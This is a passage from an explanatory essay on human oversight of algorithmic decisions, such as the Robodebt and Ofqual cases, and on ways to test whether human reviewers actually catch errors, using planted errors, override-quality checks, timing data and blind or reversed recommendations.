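Green surveyed 41 policies, comprising laws, official guidance and the manuals of two kinds of risk assessment, and found three approaches to human oversight. Twenty of the policies, all proposed or enacted laws, restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials keep their discretion and may depart from the algorithm. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" human input, which usually means people can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much.

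Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Second, if a policy permits a dubious algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, but the person can't do this effectively, the policy makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. A ban on solely automated decisions is the weakest protection, because many of the most controversial algorithms, such as those that produce scores for judges, already leave the final decision to a person.

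He proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If the algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, human review can't make it acceptable. The agency would also need evidence that its planned form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The justification would then go to the public for democratic review, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

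This would have required Robodebt's designers to explain in public why an annual average could prove a fortnightly debt. But voters who will never receive a debt letter might approve of a bad system because the government promises to recover money from welfare claimants. A software update can also make the evidence out of date, so approval would have to lapse after a major change. Agencies would still have to measure how reviewers perform, because Green's proposal requires them to supply that evidence.

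### Conditions under which oversight can work

Later writers have accepted much of Green's evidence but tried to specify when oversight succeeds. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), give four conditions for an effective overseer:

- causal power, meaning the ability to change what the system does or its effects;
- knowledge of the relevant parts of the situation;
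- self-control, so that tiredness or distraction doesn't stop the person from acting on their own judgement;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person actually wants to do the job of an overseer.

The EDPS briefing of 2025 gives good examples of the first two. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX had controls but didn't know enough about the aircraft's software, which sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Limited information and poor training left them struggling to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

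Approval fatigue is a failure of self-control. A user who approves an AI agent's every step just to get a task finished has the wrong intentions for an overseer, and so does a benefits reviewer whose manager counts closed files. More training would do little to help such a reviewer, and a better screen would not help Ofqual's advisers at all.

The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand difficult cases to a person. A system can be uncertain about a case and have no mechanism for passing it on, so designers have to build one. In the EDPS's example, a welfare system should alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the decisions are automated and to apply effective oversight. This presumption would avoid many arguments about whether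 a person really made the decision, although the EDPS says that it isn't interpreting the law.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways a person can achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, or working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. They also argue that front-line reviewers are only one layer of oversight. Other people should look for patterns across many decisions and redesign the system, and compliance staff should enforce the rules. This answers part of Green's criticism, because a reviewer who can't detect a biased pattern from single files may not need to if a colleague examines all the files together.

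The four conditions are still easier to list than to verify. An agency can confirm from its job descriptions that reviewers have authority to override, but not that they notice errors. The legal tests also differ from the definitions researchers prefer. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions. Reviewers who correct half of the agency's errors but wrongly change one in a hundred correct decisions have real influence and may well satisfy the ICO, yet by the final-error formula they make the agency's decisions worse.

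The right measurements depend on why an organisation uses human reviewers. Crootof and colleagues, whose work Crick summarises, point out that organisations involve people in automated systems for different reasons, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions, slowing things down or giving the public someone to talk to. A reviewer who explains a refusal to a claimant and listens to the reply may be valuable without catching many errors. The measurements below are for reviewers whose job is to catch errors.

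### Why a 1% override rate proves nothing

Without knowing how often the system is wrong, nobody can say what override rate would show that a reviewer is independent. But the override rate is the easiest measure to collect, and people often treat it as evidence of independence. Hennis, for example, advises that a reviewer should depart from the system "often enough to prove the route is real".

The agency's reviewers read 60,000 claims, 600 of which were decided wrongly. If they override 600 decisions, their override rate is 1%, whether they corrected all 600 errors or overturned 600 correct decisions.

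| What the reviewers do | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every error and change nothing else | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct half of the errors and make as many new ones | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Override one file in a hundred without reading any | 6 | 594 | 1,188 |

If the system were wrong 20% of the time instead, it would make 12,000 errors in the 60,000 files. Reviewers who overrode 1% of its decisions would then catch at most 5% of those errors.

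An override rate of zero is more informative, though interpreting it still requires some idea of the system's accuracy. If reviewers override nothing in a pile that contains 600 errors, they have caught none of them. But if the system is wrong 1% of the time, a sample of 50 files will contain no errors about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and a reviewer given such a sample should override nothing.

The override rate is also easy to manipulate. If managers set a target of 3%, reviewers can reach it by changing payments by a penny. An agency could count only overrides that change whether a claimant is paid or move the amount substantially, but reviewers under pressure to meet the target would still have a reason to change doubtful cases they would otherwise leave alone.

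To judge the quality of overrides, the agency can pick 200 at random and have those cases decided again under the double-blind procedure described earlier, with the override hidden too. In the second row of the table, about half of the overrides would turn out to be right. The agency also has to check some approvals this way, because otherwise it can't find the errors that reviewers missed.

### Planted errors

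Missed errors are rare among approvals, so looking for them directly takes a lot of work. In the second row of the table, the 59,400 approvals contain 300 missed errors. A random sample of 1,000 approvals would contain about five of them.

Planting errors is much more efficient. The agency takes an old claim whose correct answer it has established, changes the name and other identifying details, attaches a wrong decision and puts the file in a reviewer's queue. Airports test their staff similarly, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the agency can estimate that they catch 50% of errors of that kind, give or take 10 percentage points. Reviewers can read the 100 files in 25 hours, whereas they would need 2,500 hours to read the 10,000 or so files it would take to encounter 100 natural errors.

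A few planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who isn't reading at all, but not to rank staff. A reviewer who normally catches half of the errors would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But a reviewer who catches five out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so a manager who disciplined the lowest scorers would mostly be punishing them for bad luck.

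Together with the check on overrides, planted errors also produce an estimate of the system's own error rate. If reviewers made 600 overrides, half of them were right, and reviewers catch half of all errors, then the files contained about

600 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 600 errors,

or 1% of 60,000. The 300 wrong overrides came from the other 59,400 files, so reviewers spoil about 0.5% of correct decisions. These are the two rates that the agency needs to work out whether review reduces errors. At these values it changes nothing, because the reviewers correct 300 decisions and spoil 300.

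The calculation is accurate only if the planted errors resemble the system's real ones. Suppose half of the real errors are wrong sums, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and the other half are omitted children, which they catch 10% of the time. Their true detection rate is 50%. A manager who plants only wrong sums, because they are easier to fake or because the manager wants a good result, will measure 90%. Someone outside the review team should therefore choose the errors and base them on mistakes that claimants' appeals or repeated decisions have revealed.

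Planted errors must also be rare. If the agency planted 6,000 of them, about one file in ten would be wrong, and reviewers would probably become more alert than usual. Planting a hundred would barely change the proportion of wrong files. Reviewers may still learn to recognise planted files, for example if they all have an old form or an unusual claim number, or they may warn each other. The agency must also keep planted refusals from reaching real people. It can use invented claimants and block the letters and payments in software that the reviewers can't see.

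### Time and traces of reading

Time per case can show that a review did not happen. Nobody can read a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review did happen, since reviewers can leave files open without reading them.

Averages can also hide the pattern that the ICO found. A manager who spends 200 minutes on 100 job applications averages two minutes per application, but could be spending eight minutes on each of 20 green candidates, one minute on each of 30 amber ones, and 12 seconds on each of 50 red ones. An inspector should therefore look at the times separately for each outcome, especially for decisions that hurt people.

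Software can record whether a reviewer opened the payslips before approving a refusal for excess income. This is stronger evidence than review time alone, though a reviewer can open a document without reading it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that staff justify important decisions in their own words. An inspector can then check whether the reasons refer to facts in the file and whether the same sentence appears in hundreds of files. The check for repeated sentences is less reliable now that reviewers can ask a language model to word each one differently.

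### Hiding or reversing the output

Blind decisions can also show how much the output influences reviewers. The agency could take 200 cases with planted errors and show the system's wrong answer with half of them and no answer with the rest. If the reviewers get 3% of claims wrong when they decide alone, they should get about 97 of the 100 blind cases right. If they get only 50 right when they see the wrong answer, seeing it has led to about 47 more mistakes. In that case, the reviewers evidently have the skill and the documents to do the job, and the agency should change how it presents the cases before it pays for more training.

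This comparison is informative only for files where someone has established the correct answer. In ordinary files, a difference is not always a fault. When the agency's reviewers disagree with the system without having seen its output, the reviewer is usually wrong, so reviewers who see the output and drop most of their objections are often right to do so.

A more direct test is to give two reviewers the same file, one with a recommendation to pay and the other with a recommendation to refuse. If both decide from the evidence, they should usually reach the same answer. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong recommendations and rarely reject a right one, then in about 100 of 200 pairs both reviewers will approve the recommendation they saw, and identical claims will get opposite results. The test shows what a reviewer would have done if the system had recommended the opposite, which is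 close to the question the courts faced in the SCHUFA and Uber cases. Because one recommendation in every pair is wrong, the agency has to spread these files thinly through the normal work, like other planted errors.

Second reviewers can undermine both tests if they see the original decision letter in the file or know which answer their manager expects. If an agency rewards its reviewers for agreeing with each other, they will learn to give the most common answer. The people who select the files and compare the results should not report to the manager whose team they are testing, for the same reason that an auditor should not let an operator choose the queries.

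In a year, the benefits agency might plant 200 errors, redecide 200 overrides, and redecide 1,000 approvals to look for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. If each planted file takes an hour to prepare and two people redecide each of the 1,200 other files, the programme would take about 850 of the reviewers' 15,000 hours, plus a little time to settle disagreements. The agency would review 3,400 fewer claims and, at a detection rate of 50%, correct about 17 fewer errors. It could also run a smaller version on old files before the system goes into service, which would supply the evidence that Green wants agencies to publish before they adopt an algorithm.
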